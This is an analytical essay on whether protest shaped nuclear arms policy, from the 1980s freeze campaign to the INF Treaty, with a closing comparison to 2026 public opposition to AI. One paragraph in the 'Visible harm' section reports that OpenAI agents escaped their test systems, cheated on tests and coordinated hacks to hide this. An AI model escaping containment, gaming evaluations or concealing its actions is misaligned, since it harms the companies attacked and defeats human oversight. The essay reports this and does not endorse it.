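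Forsberg and her colleagues had planned to build local support for several years before approaching Congress, but politicians acted sooner. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and a House version failed narrowly in August. The November elections added 26 supporters, and the House passed a resolution by a wide margin in May 1983.

By then amendments had removed most of the resolution's force. It was not binding, applied only to weapons whose limits both superpowers could agree how to verify, and would lapse if arms reductions did not follow in time. Within weeks both houses voted money for the MX missile. Members could do this because the freeze had increasingly become, as the National Academies observed in *The Nuclear Freeze*, a symbol of support for arms control and opposition to Reagan's approach. Voting for it did not commit them to stopping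 any particular weapon. The Senate rejected the freeze that autumn.

The campaign may have had more effect on the MX budget. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited it with a December 1982 vote to withhold production money, which they called the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme. It was not the first, since Congress had shut down Safeguard in 1975, and the vote only delayed the money. Cortright credits a parallel campaign against the MX with helping to reduce the planned force from 200 missiles to 50.

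In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile shield, which let him offer his own way to escape the nuclear threat without a freeze. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him in July 1982 as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. If that argument helped persuade Reagan, the freeze movement unintentionally helped revive missile defence, which many arms control campaigners had opposed in 1969.

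In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made Americans warier of agreements with Moscow. Press coverage of the freeze declined after that year. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, endorsed the freeze but made little use of it in his campaign, and Reagan beat him easily. Maar treats the election as a defeat for the freeze campaign. Cortright thinks Maar exaggerates the defeat, since SANE and other groups kept growing. The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987.

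The superpowers never adopted a freeze, but Wittner considers the campaign's objectives achieved by the early 1990s, because both countries had stopped testing and deploying new weapons and had begun to reduce their arsenals. By then, however, the end of the Cold War had removed much of the reason to build more weapons.

### Protests against new missiles in Western Europe

In December 1979 NATO decided to station hundreds of American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, while offering Moscow talks on limiting such weapons. The Soviet Union was already deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. Many Europeans concluded that the superpowers were preparing to fight a nuclear war in Europe.

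About 400,000 people demonstrated in Amsterdam in 1981 and 550,000 in The Hague in 1983. In Britain, CND grew from 9,000 members in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985. In September 1981, 36 women walked from Cardiff to Greenham Common, an air base in southern England that was due to receive 96 cruise missiles. They set up a camp and soon began blockading the base. In December 1982, 30,000 women linked arms around its nine-mile fence. The first missiles arrived anyway in November 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva.

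The Europeans failed to stop the missiles but probably influenced the opening of those talks. Reagan recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that Haig wanted to negotiate fairly soon, partly because of "growing political sentiment in favor of unilateral disarmament" in Europe. Like the secretary of state in 1958, Haig worried that the United States would lose allies because of public opinion in their countries. After the West German chancellor visited in May 1981, Reagan promised to give negotiation and deployment equal weight. The American freeze campaign was only beginning to reach beyond established activists that year, so it is very unlikely to have caused the promise.

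The American campaign is more likely to have influenced the talks about long-range missiles, which opened in June 1982, three months after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution. These dates fit Knopf's finding that the campaign led the administration to negotiate sooner than it had planned.

### Why Reagan signed the INF Treaty

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated the cruise missiles, Pershing IIs and SS-20s, and let each country's inspectors verify this on the other's territory. Wittner argues that protest pushed Reagan towards such an agreement. His best evidence is that in the autumn of 1983 Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to the Soviet leader at the time and propose eliminating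 all nuclear weapons.

The historian Stephanie Freeman found further references to the movement in the records of Reagan's National Security Council. She told Johnson (2024), in *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman*, that Reagan met the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott in December 1982 and later mentioned her in arms control meetings. He thought the activists' proposals were dangerous and wanted to prove that his policy of "peace through strength" would reduce nuclear weapons.

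Griffith (2025), reviewing Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks she exaggerates the activists' influence. In 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the NATO missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs, and he kept to this "zero option" until they accepted it. He rejected the freeze movement's demand to stop deployment, and later traded the missiles he sent to Europe for the Soviet SS-20s. This is also a serious argument against the freeze as a policy, because a freeze in 1982 would have left the SS-20s in place and kept out the missiles he traded for them. Reason's *Nuclear Freeze?* (1982) raised a related objection, that a freeze would make the Soviet gains of the previous decade permanent and prevent the replacement of large, inaccurate warheads with smaller, more accurate ones.

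Krauthammer's more fundamental objection was that peace depended on the intentions and power of the governments that held the weapons. After Reagan's death in 2004 he wrote that "the key to peace was never arms control", in a passage from his column *Critics’ praise of Reagan rings hollow* that the National Center for Public Policy Research quoted in *Krauthammer* (2004). He credited Reagan's pressure with bringing down an overextended Soviet empire, and pointed out that supporters of the freeze had opposed nearly every part of that policy. He had a point about intentions, since the danger of war receded in the late 1980s while both arsenals were still enormous. But pressure alone does not explain why Reagan wanted deep cuts, and the Soviets immediately responded to the new missiles by ending negotiations.

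Reagan's own beliefs help explain the cuts. *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (Lettow, 2006) emphasises his personal efforts to eliminate the possibility of nuclear war. Maar replies that Reagan left much of nuclear policy to advisers who detested arms control, and that political pressure at home forced them to reconsider. Reagan's remark to Shultz supports both views. He was thinking about political pressure, but few other presidents would have responded by suggesting abolition.

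Gorbachev's leadership best explains the timing of the INF Treaty. The protests peaked between 1981 and 1983, but agreement came only after he took power in 1985. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that any deal on medium-range missiles also cover long-range weapons and missile defence, which made the treaty possible. Freeman reports that Gorbachev later said his conversations with activists at a Moscow conference that month had shaped the decision. He had reasons to flatter Western peace groups, so his account is not conclusive, but the conference did come just before the change.

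Protest therefore probably led to earlier negotiations and made Reagan speak more carefully about nuclear war, but it had much less effect on the terms he offered. The treaty did remove the missiles that Europeans had marched against, but only after the deployment they had tried to prevent.

### Comparison with the earlier campaigns

Officials rarely credit protesters with influencing policy, but the Reagan papers show that his staff wrote at length about the freeze movement, which they feared and wanted to defeat. The negotiators of the NPT and the 1971 safeguards rules left few such records, which strengthens the case that they felt no comparable pressure.

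The freeze campaign also suggests that the size of a protest does not reliably predict its effect. A few thousand suburban residents and scientists helped stop Sentinel within months, while the largest rally in American history up to that time led only to a resolution that did not halt any weapons program. The residents objected to a specific plan, whereas freeze supporters wanted an agreement that the president opposed and that required Soviet consent.

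Reagan's response to the freeze campaign is weak evidence of how Nixon responded to protest ten years earlier. Freeman thinks the activists of the 1980s had unusual influence because Reagan and Gorbachev shared their ultimate aim of abolishing nuclear weapons. Nixon and Kissinger did not share that aim. The freeze campaign is even less relevant to IAEA safeguards, because its supporters wanted to restrain the superpowers' own arsenals.

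## Studies of whether protest changes nuclear policy

Researchers who have compared campaigns across decades or countries disagree about whether protest changes nuclear policy. The historian Lawrence Wittner attributes arms control mainly to popular pressure. Marco Giugni's *Useless Protest* (2007) found that American peace protests had no measurable effect in the direction protesters wanted. They disagree partly because Wittner looked mainly at what officials said and signed, while Giugni looked at what the government spent.

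### Wittner's evidence from government files

Wittner's *Confronting the Bomb* condenses a three-volume history he published between 1993 and 2003. Bone recounts in *Peace Through Protest?* that Wittner had campaigned against the bomb himself and assumed that the campaigns had been "ineffectual". He changed his mind after finding in government records that officials had followed the movement closely, ordered opinion surveys and run large publicity campaigns to answer it. Wittner argues that officials compromised when the publicity failed.

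Some of this evidence is hard to dismiss. In March 1958 Eisenhower remarked privately that the new weapons were tremendously powerful but not "as powerful as is world opinion today". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House could not get Congress to fund weapons without "an arms control policy worthy of the name". In February 1987 Gorbachev told the Politburo in secret that separating medium-range missiles from the dispute over missile defence would "be our response to the state of public opinion in the world". He had less reason to flatter peace activists there than in public.

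New Politics relates that Wittner picketed the White House against new nuclear tests in the autumn of 1961 and thought it rather pointless. Years later he read an interview in which Adrian Fisher, who had been deputy director of the government's arms control agency, recalled that public pressure, including the pickets, had delayed the tests until the following April. This can only be true of atmospheric tests, because Kennedy resumed underground testing within about two weeks.

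### Whether worried officials changed course

Officials can worry about public opinion without letting it change their decisions, or cite it to support a policy they already prefer, as Dulles may have done when he argued with the Pentagon about testing. Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state from 2018 to 2021, makes this kind of objection to both Wittner and Jeffrey Knopf in *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025). He accepts that leaders knew and cared about protest, but argues, mostly from evidence in the two scholars' own books, that leaders agreed to limits only when they thought the limits served American security.

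Wittner's and Ford's accounts of the first American disarmament plan show how hard it is to tell whether protest changed policy. Wittner credits "intense public pressure" with persuading President Truman to authorise the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Ford notes that the United States, Britain and Canada had already called for international control in November 1945, before the disarmament movement was very strong. The timing supports Ford's account, although some of the scientists who had built the bomb were already lobbying by then.

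The size of the American arsenal is a bigger problem for Wittner's argument. By Ford's figures, it peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in the mid-1960s, was still about 22,000 at the end of the Cold War, and had fallen to 3,750 by 2020. Most of the reduction came after the mass movement had faded. Ford attributes it to better relations with Moscow, though he allows that officials who later took office had kept some of the movement's ideas.

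In *Better Active Today than Radioactive Tomorrow*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2004) drew the opposite lesson from the same years. Once the public lost interest, he wrote, the Pentagon decided in 1994 to stop destroying most of the strategic warheads it withdrew, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a complete test ban. In his view, government bureaucracies ignore antinuclear opinion unless somebody mobilises it. Both men could be right if better relations made deep cuts possible and the lack of public pressure made those cuts easier to limit or reverse.

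Most reviewers of Wittner's books have shared his sympathies. Peace Magazine's review, *Toward Nuclear Abolition*, calls his argument about the late 1980s "air-tight". Pearson (1999), in the review *Resisting The Bomb*, was less sure, and asked whether the "ambiguous victory" of the 1960s belonged to the movement or to statesmen who shared their people's anxieties. New Politics admires the trilogy but thinks Wittner makes Kennedy's terms in the Cuban missile crisis sound too conciliatory. Wittner also lists South Africa's decision to scrap its bombs among the responses to antinuclear agitation, but the end of the Cold War explains it at least as well.

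Even Ford concedes that protest had one clear success, Carter's 1978 decision to put off producing the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation. Ford attributes the decision to pressure from disarmament campaigners, whom Moscow had encouraged. But Carter also secretly ordered components for the weapon that could be assembled within 48 hours. As with Sentinel, the president could act without Soviet consent.

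### Knopf's routes from protest to negotiation

In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Knopf asked what makes the United States willing to negotiate, a narrower question than Wittner's. He had joined the freeze campaign as a student and worked against the MX missile as an intern, and he wanted to know whether any of this work had made a difference.

He proposes three ways protest could change nuclear policy. Politicians may fear that they will lose marginal voters over the issue at the next election. Protesters may work with members of Congress or other prominent people who share some of their aims, and so strengthen those allies. They may also supply ideas that officials then use against their rivals inside the government. The last two do not require most of the public to care about the subject, which matters because fallout and missile defence seldom decided elections.

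Knopf's statistical test linked protest to American decisions to seek strategic arms talks, after controlling for other possible causes. Such a test can include years with little protest as well as famous campaigns, which guards against studying only the successful campaigns. But the United States opened very few sets of strategic talks, so one or two cases can strongly affect the result.

Knopf's case studies cover the protests against testing, missile defence and the arms race of the 1980s. He distinguishes between campaigns that only make a government negotiate and those that also determine what it negotiates about. The freeze campaign led to negotiations but did not determine their subject. Eisenhower was already open to arms control but preferred his own proposals, such as sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Knopf credits protest in the United States and abroad with making a test ban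 Eisenhower's top arms control priority.

Knopf finds that campaigners can also help when the Senate considers a treaty, provided they support what the president has negotiated. *Hawks, Doves, and Arms Control* (2018) suggests that their support may not be enough, because a president with a dovish reputation lacks credibility when he proposes reductions and needs the endorsement of well-informed legislators. Carter had trouble getting that endorsement for SALT II, and a larger peace movement might not have secured it for him.

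Ford's most damaging criticism concerns SALT. Knopf acknowledges that President Johnson took up strategic arms talks when citizen activism was "a relatively unimportant part of the domestic equation". This exception is important because there are so few talks to study. Knopf can still argue that protest affected Nixon's decision to go ahead with the talks, but not that it led to the original proposal.

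Ford is less convincing on Reagan. He first reports Knopf as saying that the freeze movement almost entirely explains Reagan's willingness to negotiate on nuclear arms, but then responds to a narrower claim about Reagan's willingness to negotiate the INF Treaty. Most of Ford's examples concern the terms of agreements, over which Knopf says protesters have little influence. For example, in June 1982 Reagan's negotiators proposed limiting each country to 110 heavy missiles. This would have allowed the United States the 100 MX missiles it then planned, while requiring the Soviet Union to cut its force of more than 300 SS-18s. The freeze campaign could have hurried Reagan into the talks without influencing that proposal.

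### Giugni's statistical tests

Giugni compared three explanations of how movements affect policy. In the first, protest works by itself. In the second, it first wins over politicians or the public, who then change policy. In the third, which he expected to fit the evidence best, protest works only when it coincides with support from political allies, favourable public opinion or both.

To test these ideas, he counted American protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times* from 1975 to 1995, and compared each year's total with the change in policy a year later. The table shows some of his results. Each figure is the number of standard deviations by which policy moved when the factor on the left rose by one standard deviation. Environmentalists wanted a positive figure, while peace campaigners and opponents of nuclear power wanted a negative one. An asterisk marks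 results that would occur by chance less than 10% of the time if there were no real effect.

| Factor, one year earlier | Federal environmental spending | Nuclear share of electricity | Defence spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest alone | 0.02 | −0.31 | 0.45* |
| Protest with statements of support from politicians | 0.48* | −0.29 | 0.32 |
| Protest with favourable public opinion | 0.17 | −0.49* | 0.35 |
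| All three together | 0.66* | −0.44* | 0.29 |

Giugni concluded that environmentalists had some influence when politicians supported them, and that opponents of nuclear power had some when the public supported them. Peace campaigners had no influence under any combination of these conditions. More peace protest led politicians to make more statements in favour of peace the following year, but those statements did not lead to lower defence spending. Similarly, the House of Representatives endorsed a nuclear freeze in 1983 and then voted to fund the MX missile.

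The top right-hand figure more likely reflects people marching for peace because the defence budget was rising, and it kept rising, than marches causing the increase. The same problem makes it hard to conclude that the marches achieved nothing, since spending might have grown faster without them. Giugni accepts that a movement can succeed by preventing a change, and that his method would not detect this kind of success.

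He also acknowledges that he had at most about twenty yearly observations for each test and could not control for other factors, such as Soviet behaviour or the state of the economy. He ran 25 tests of protest in combination with allies or public opinion. Six met his loosest standard of significance, but one of those showed the opposite of the effect the movement wanted, and chance alone would produce two or three. The results suggest that these combinations influenced policy, but the evidence is fragile.

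Defence spending is also a poor measure of arms control, because a treaty can limit tests or interceptors without saving much money. Giugni's data series begins in 1975, after the test ban, the halt to Sentinel and the ABM Treaty, so it cannot show whether protest influenced any of them.

### Three countries compared

Giugni's *Social protest and policy change* (2004) compared the United States with Italy and Switzerland. In *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, Giugni and Yamasaki (2009) reanalysed the book's data using a method that identifies combinations of conditions instead of average effects. They selected 30 periods of clearly strong or weak protest and recorded whether public opinion was favourable, whether the movement had strong allies in parliament, and whether policy clearly changed direction within two years, or five for nuclear power. The totals below come from their data.

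| Movement | Policy changed after strong protest | Policy changed after weak protest |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 3 of 4 periods | 0 of 5 periods |
| Against nuclear power | 1 of 4 periods | 1 of 4 periods |
| Peace | 1 of 6 periods | 5 of 7 periods |

Across all the movements, policy changed about as often after weak protest as after strong protest, but this varied greatly between movements. Military policy mostly changed when few people were protesting. Some of those periods, such as 1987 to 1989 in the United States, coincided with the end of the Cold War, which gave governments a reason to reconsider military spending regardless of protest.

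The two changes in nuclear power policy came about quite differently. In Italy, protest surged after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Nearly all the parties had supported nuclear power, but they switched sides before a 1987 referendum that led to a moratorium. Swiss voters approved a ten-year moratorium in 1990, when street protest had long been declining but opponents had steady support in parliament. Hostile public opinion was the only one of the three conditions present in both countries.

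Giugni and Yamasaki say that their results largely confirm the earlier ones, and both sets of results indicate that protest was never sufficient by itself. But they differ on the role of allies. In the American statistics, environmentalists succeeded when politicians spoke up for them, while in the new analysis they succeeded when they had few allies in parliament. The two studies measured allies differently, which may explain the contradiction. The new method also requires a cut-off between strong and weak allies, which the researchers chose partly to reduce the number of contradictory cases. A slightly different cut-off could have produced different combinations.

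### Meyer on when protest grows

David Meyer offers a reason why peace protest so often accompanies policies that protesters dislike. Some people are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but they rarely reach a large public unless experts and politicians disagree among themselves. When they do, officials losing the argument inside the government have a reason to look for support outside it, as some of its scientific advisers did over Sentinel.

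Meyer argues that mass protest typically begins when a government departs from established policy and excludes the people who object. It declines when the government includes some of them again or returns to something like the old policy. Reagan's first years fit this pattern well. If Meyer is right, protest is better at restoring a policy that already has influential supporters than at winning a new one. That would help explain why the superpowers resumed negotiations but never adopted a freeze.

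This also makes the protest's influence harder to separate from that of the split among officials that helped start it. The dissenting officials might have won the argument later without any marches. Meyer suggests tracking doctrine, new weapons, budgets, negotiations and presidential speeches over long periods, because effects can take years to appear. That is sensible, but other causes also have more time to operate over a longer period, and a claim that protest matters "eventually" is difficult to disprove.

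### Explanations based on state interest

James Cameron explains the agreements of 1963 to 1972 mainly as superpower responses to shared threats, but he also challenges an older version of the state-interest view. Many strategists assumed that arms control was meant to produce stability, meaning that neither side could gain by striking first. In 1985 Thomas Schelling, one of the most prominent, complained that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over numbers while missiles became faster and more accurate. Cameron replies that stability was never the only aim, since Washington and Moscow also wanted to preserve their dominance, and Washington kept improving its weapons to reassure its allies. His account explains why new weapons so often accompanied the treaties, which is puzzling in a history of protest.

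*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. If so, public pressure may have mattered even when a treaty served the national interest. Officials' ideas of the national interest can also change, as Kissinger's reversal on limiting missile defences shows, and Knopf argues that activism can help change what a government wants. Ford and Cameron are most persuasive where officials wanted an agreement before any protest began, as with the NPT.

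### Shared causes, few cases and missing Soviet records

The events that bring people into the streets also push governments to act, which makes the effect of protest hard to isolate. A review of Giugni's book, *Social Protest and Policy Change*, calls this a continuing problem and uses Vietnam as an example. The number of protests has no clear relationship to spending on the war, yet memoirs and archives suggest that the movement helped end conscription. Felix Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, concludes that researchers have to explain how a movement has its effect. They can do this for Sentinel, where complaints from residents reached the members of Congress who controlled its funding. The link from marches to the opening of SALT is much harder to trace.

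People are more likely to remember campaigns that came before an agreement, which can make protest seem more effective than it was. Knopf's three case studies all concern large protests that preceded negotiations, and they do not include the NPT, which governments concluded with little protest. The effect of protest can also be underestimated, because activists often remember a partial success as a defeat and nobody can count the weapons that governments decided not to propose.

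Nearly all the evidence comes from the American side of the negotiations. Knopf set out to explain why the United States was willing to talk, but an agreement also required Soviet willingness. Bone notes that Soviet leaders were much better shielded from public opinion, though not completely, and Ford adds that protest therefore put more pressure on democracies than on their opponents. American protest could still have affected Moscow by changing what Soviet leaders expected Congress to do. Records of Soviet deliberations, such as the Politburo's discussion in 1987, could show whether it did. Historians would need a similar record for 1968, when Moscow agreed to discuss missile defences after resisting the idea the year before.

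## The nuclear record as a precedent for public opposition to AI

People who want to stop the development of AI usually cite the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, while people who want it to continue cite the campaigns against nuclear power stations. Both arguments depend on the protesters having been powerful.

### How each side uses the nuclear campaigns

In September 2026 Lovely argued that opponents of the AI companies do not have to "reinvent the wheel". He mainly admires how the nuclear freeze campaign won support. Its demand was easy to understand and applied to both superpowers, and its supporters ranged from radical pacifists to retired admirals and advocates of a balanced budget. He adds that Reagan's militarism helped unite them. The 1982 ballot results confirm that the campaign was popular. They are much weaker evidence that it changed weapons policy, and an AI freeze campaign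 would have to change policy.

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, written by the organisers of a walkout on 20 October 2026, says that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But new American missiles arrived in Europe seventeen months after the march, and the two governments did not agree to remove them until 1987.

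Rothman attacked the comparison on 1 December 2026, a day after Semafor reported on a new campaign by a group that wants to freeze AI development. He calls such people the most dogmatic opponents of AI and relies on Krauthammer's view that the nuclear freeze was a poor strategy. But whether a freeze would work has little bearing on whether the campaigners were good at winning support, which is what Lovely wants to copy.

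Reason's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone* argues that the antinuclear movement of the 1970s "effectively destroyed civilian nuclear power in America", and warns that resentment over data centres and lost jobs could do the same to AI. The article overstates what the protesters achieved, since reactor orders had already collapsed by 1975, largely for economic reasons.

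The article's argument about AI itself is better. An AI tutor or diagnostic tool is useful only if schools, doctors and patients are willing to use it and share their data, whereas people could use a reactor's electricity without approving of the reactor. Public distrust could therefore hold back some uses of AI without organised protest, which was never true of nuclear power.

### What researchers have compared

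Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology have mostly studied governments and scientists. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. She sorts them into four problem areas (the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation), none of which is public protest.

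Her method may explain part of the gap. Her listed search terms include "arms control", "nonproliferation" and "IAEA", but she lists none about movements or public opinion, so her search could have missed a study of the freeze and AI. Still, if many such studies existed, some would probably have appeared in the reference lists she also checked.

Hatz lists the usual objections to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably. She thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because we learn something even when it shows that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

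Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, such as giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear work. The shock of the bomb had made this possible before any mass movement existed. Campaigners for an AI treaty may need a similar shock more than large marches to get the same hearing.

### The opposition in 2026

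*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought development was too slow. These figures do not amount to support for a freeze. Support for SALT II fell sharply once voters heard the case against it, and no AI treaty or ban has yet faced a comparable campaign against it.

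Few people have protested against AI in the streets. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people gathered outside the software conference on 17 September. *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (KQED, 2026) describes a crowd of about the same size outside OpenAI's San Francisco office during the October walkout. Activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses in all. If each rally had been as small as San Francisco's, the national total would have been about 1,200, whereas SANE drew 20,000 people to a single rally in 1960.

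The organisations behind the walkout are much larger than the crowds. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable in August 2026, and its partners for the walkout included National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, began a separate campaign in February. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) reports that this campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in five states.

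AI also faces opposition on the right. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reports on Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger guardrails on AI. Its "America First" platform would be hard to combine with a joint halt negotiated with a foreign rival. The freeze campaign had the advantage that its liberal and conservative supporters were voting for the same proposal.

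Opponents have had far more success against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI. On 3 November 2026, 46 of 47 local votes on whether to restrict data centres went against them, by the Telegraph's count in nuclear-news' *America’s AI backlash will change the world* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The only exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, a city of 794 people, where about three quarters of voters rejected a proposal to slow large industrial projects.

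Two bills in Congress, summarised in Resistbot's petition *No More Blank Checks for AI*, would go further. One would stop new and expanded AI data centres nationwide until Congress had passed safeguards. The other would pause the most advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders urging candidates to start talking about the issue. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that four nonprofits have sued five companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to freeze their most advanced work.

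Many of the people building AI share the worry. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow the technology down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Irreplaceable quotes Anthropic's chief executive calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warning that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The heads of the American nuclear weapons programme never supported the protesters' case in this way. According to Meyer, protest tends to grow when experts and officials disagree among themselves, so the conditions for a larger movement seem to exist already.

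### What the government has agreed with the companies

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies have since promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

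The October walkout cannot have produced the accord, because the accord came three weeks earlier. The employees' letter, the Sanders bill and years of public unease did precede it. But the protesters wanted a freeze on AI development, and the accord only has an auditor check how a company develops AI. The accord also involves only one government, so it is closer to domestic regulation than to any of the nuclear treaties. To establish whether fear of the public influenced it, historians would need private papers like those that revealed Eisenhower's and Reagan's worries.

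### An attempt to put numbers on protest

One researcher, who had taken part in several AI protests, tried to estimate how much protest contributed to the restraint of earlier technologies. He looked for cases that resembled AI in who was driving the technology and why people wanted to stop it. He estimated how likely each outcome was with the protests and without them, then subtracted the second figure from the first. The table gives some of his results.

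| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reagan's move towards the freeze campaign's position | 20 to 40 |
| The arms treaties that followed | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden's decision against the bomb | 1 to 15 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of its Soviet nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations, 2011 to 2023 | 10 to 30 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30 to 60 |
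| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30 to 50 |

Suppose a treaty had a 40 per cent chance without protest and a 60 per cent chance with it. Protest then added 20 percentage points, even if the governments did sign the treaty. His original method subtracted the chance without protest from 100, which would have credited protest with 60 points in this example. He changed the definition after a reader pointed out that it mistakenly treated anything that happened as having been certain to happen.

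Another critic objected that none of these industries could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, as AI companies might, and that governments did not consider them as important to national competition. The researcher replied that earlier industries also had a lot to lose. Germany's 2010 decision to let its reactors run longer, which it reversed a year later, was worth about €73 billion in extra profit for energy companies. The reply is stronger on money than on competition between states.

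The numbers are rough, since he spent only a few hours on each case. He also chose cases in which protest might have mattered, so the sample can't show how often protest fails. He left out the test ban and Sentinel, where the evidence for public influence is strongest. The Swedish estimate looks low for a decision that depended on a revolt inside the governing party. The gap between the first two rows is more convincing, because it fits Knopf's finding that the freeze campaign got Reagan into talks sooner but did not determine their terms.

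The cases differ in the factors that decided them, so averaging the estimates would not give a useful forecast for AI. The university that gave up the sunlight experiment, for example, had much less invested in the outcome than an AI company has in its models. Examining these differences one at a time is more informative.

### Visible harm

Fallout alarmed people because it ended up in their children's milk. The most serious AI incident so far is harder to picture. *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of the isolated computer systems where the company was testing them. The agents cheated on the tests and coordinated hacks on several companies to hide what they had done. Researchers began to understand the incident's significance only weeks later, after reading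 tens of thousands of messages. The Dreamforce rally took place ten days after Tidy's report.

An accident can mobilise people without hurting many of them. Three Mile Island released little radiation in 1979 but brought out huge crowds, because the country already had an organised movement against reactors and people had a fair idea of what a meltdown was. The same pattern probably applies to AI, which has the beginnings of such a movement, so a later incident could draw much bigger crowds. However, the crowds of 1979 did little to change the fate of American reactors.

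Irreplaceable is also organising around harms that people already notice. Its *Our Plan* lists data centres, electricity bills, layoffs and the effects of AI on children. The test ban shows a risk of this approach, because the public lost interest once the fallout was gone, even though testing continued. AI companies could likewise pay for their own power and make chatbots safer for children while continuing to build the systems campaigners fear most.

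Governments react to evidence of particular gaps in the rules. They strengthened nuclear controls because India's test and Iraq's secret programme each exposed one. The OpenAI incident could have a similar effect on rules for testing AI, even if the public takes little notice of it.

### Data centres and missile sites

The fight over data centres closely resembles the one over Sentinel. Residents then could object to missiles near their homes without having an opinion on nuclear strategy, just as voters today can worry about water or electricity bills without having one on superintelligence. Sentinel and the November votes both suggest that this kind of opposition can work quickly.

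Sentinel also shows the limits of winning this way. Nixon moved the missiles away from the cities, and people near the base in North Dakota mostly welcomed the business. Fifty years later, the one place to vote for data centres was also in North Dakota, where Applied Digital plans a $3 billion development near Harwood. A data centre that trains AI does not have to be near its users, just as a Spartan missile did not have to be near the city it defended.

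Sarkar found that opposition at home pushed West German reactor companies to look for foreign customers, and data centre developers could also go abroad.

Residents and AI safety campaigners want different things, as the homeowners and physicists did in 1968. According to Resistbot, the moratorium bill's safeguards would prevent data centres from raising utility bills, harming the environment or taking public subsidies, and would give nearby communities a say. A company could meet all these conditions and still train a dangerous model. But the Sentinel protests helped the physicists by getting senators interested in missile defence, and data centre votes could help AI safety campaigners in the same indirect way.

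### Companies, courts and money

Private companies are building AI, as they built nuclear reactors in the United States, so the campaigns against nuclear power are a closer parallel than those against the bomb, which governments built. Opponents of AI can use local permits to delay data centres, much as opponents of reactors used licensing hearings and lawsuits. But the nonprofits' lawsuit is much more speculative, because a company needs no comparable licence to train a new model and opponents therefore have none to contest.

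Some proposals would make AI development more like the French nuclear programme, which a state-owned utility carried through despite large protests. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the United States and its allies could train the most advanced models in a joint public-private project. Such a project might be safer than competition between companies, but local opponents would probably find it harder to delay.

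The economic conditions are also very different. Protesters against reactors faced an industry that was already in trouble, whereas AI companies are growing fast. Lovely notes that Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of any other company of its size. Delay could still be very expensive for AI companies because their plans need enormous investment, but opponents of AI cannot count on a weak market to help them. This difference is probably the biggest weakness of the nuclear precedent, whichever side cites it. The comparison would be much stronger if investors lost confidence in AI.

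### A rival's consent

The United States could stop Sentinel alone, but it needed Soviet agreement for the test ban, SALT and the freeze. AI campaigners face both situations. Congress could restrict American companies without another country's agreement, but a worldwide halt would need the consent of China, whose government American protesters cannot influence by voting.

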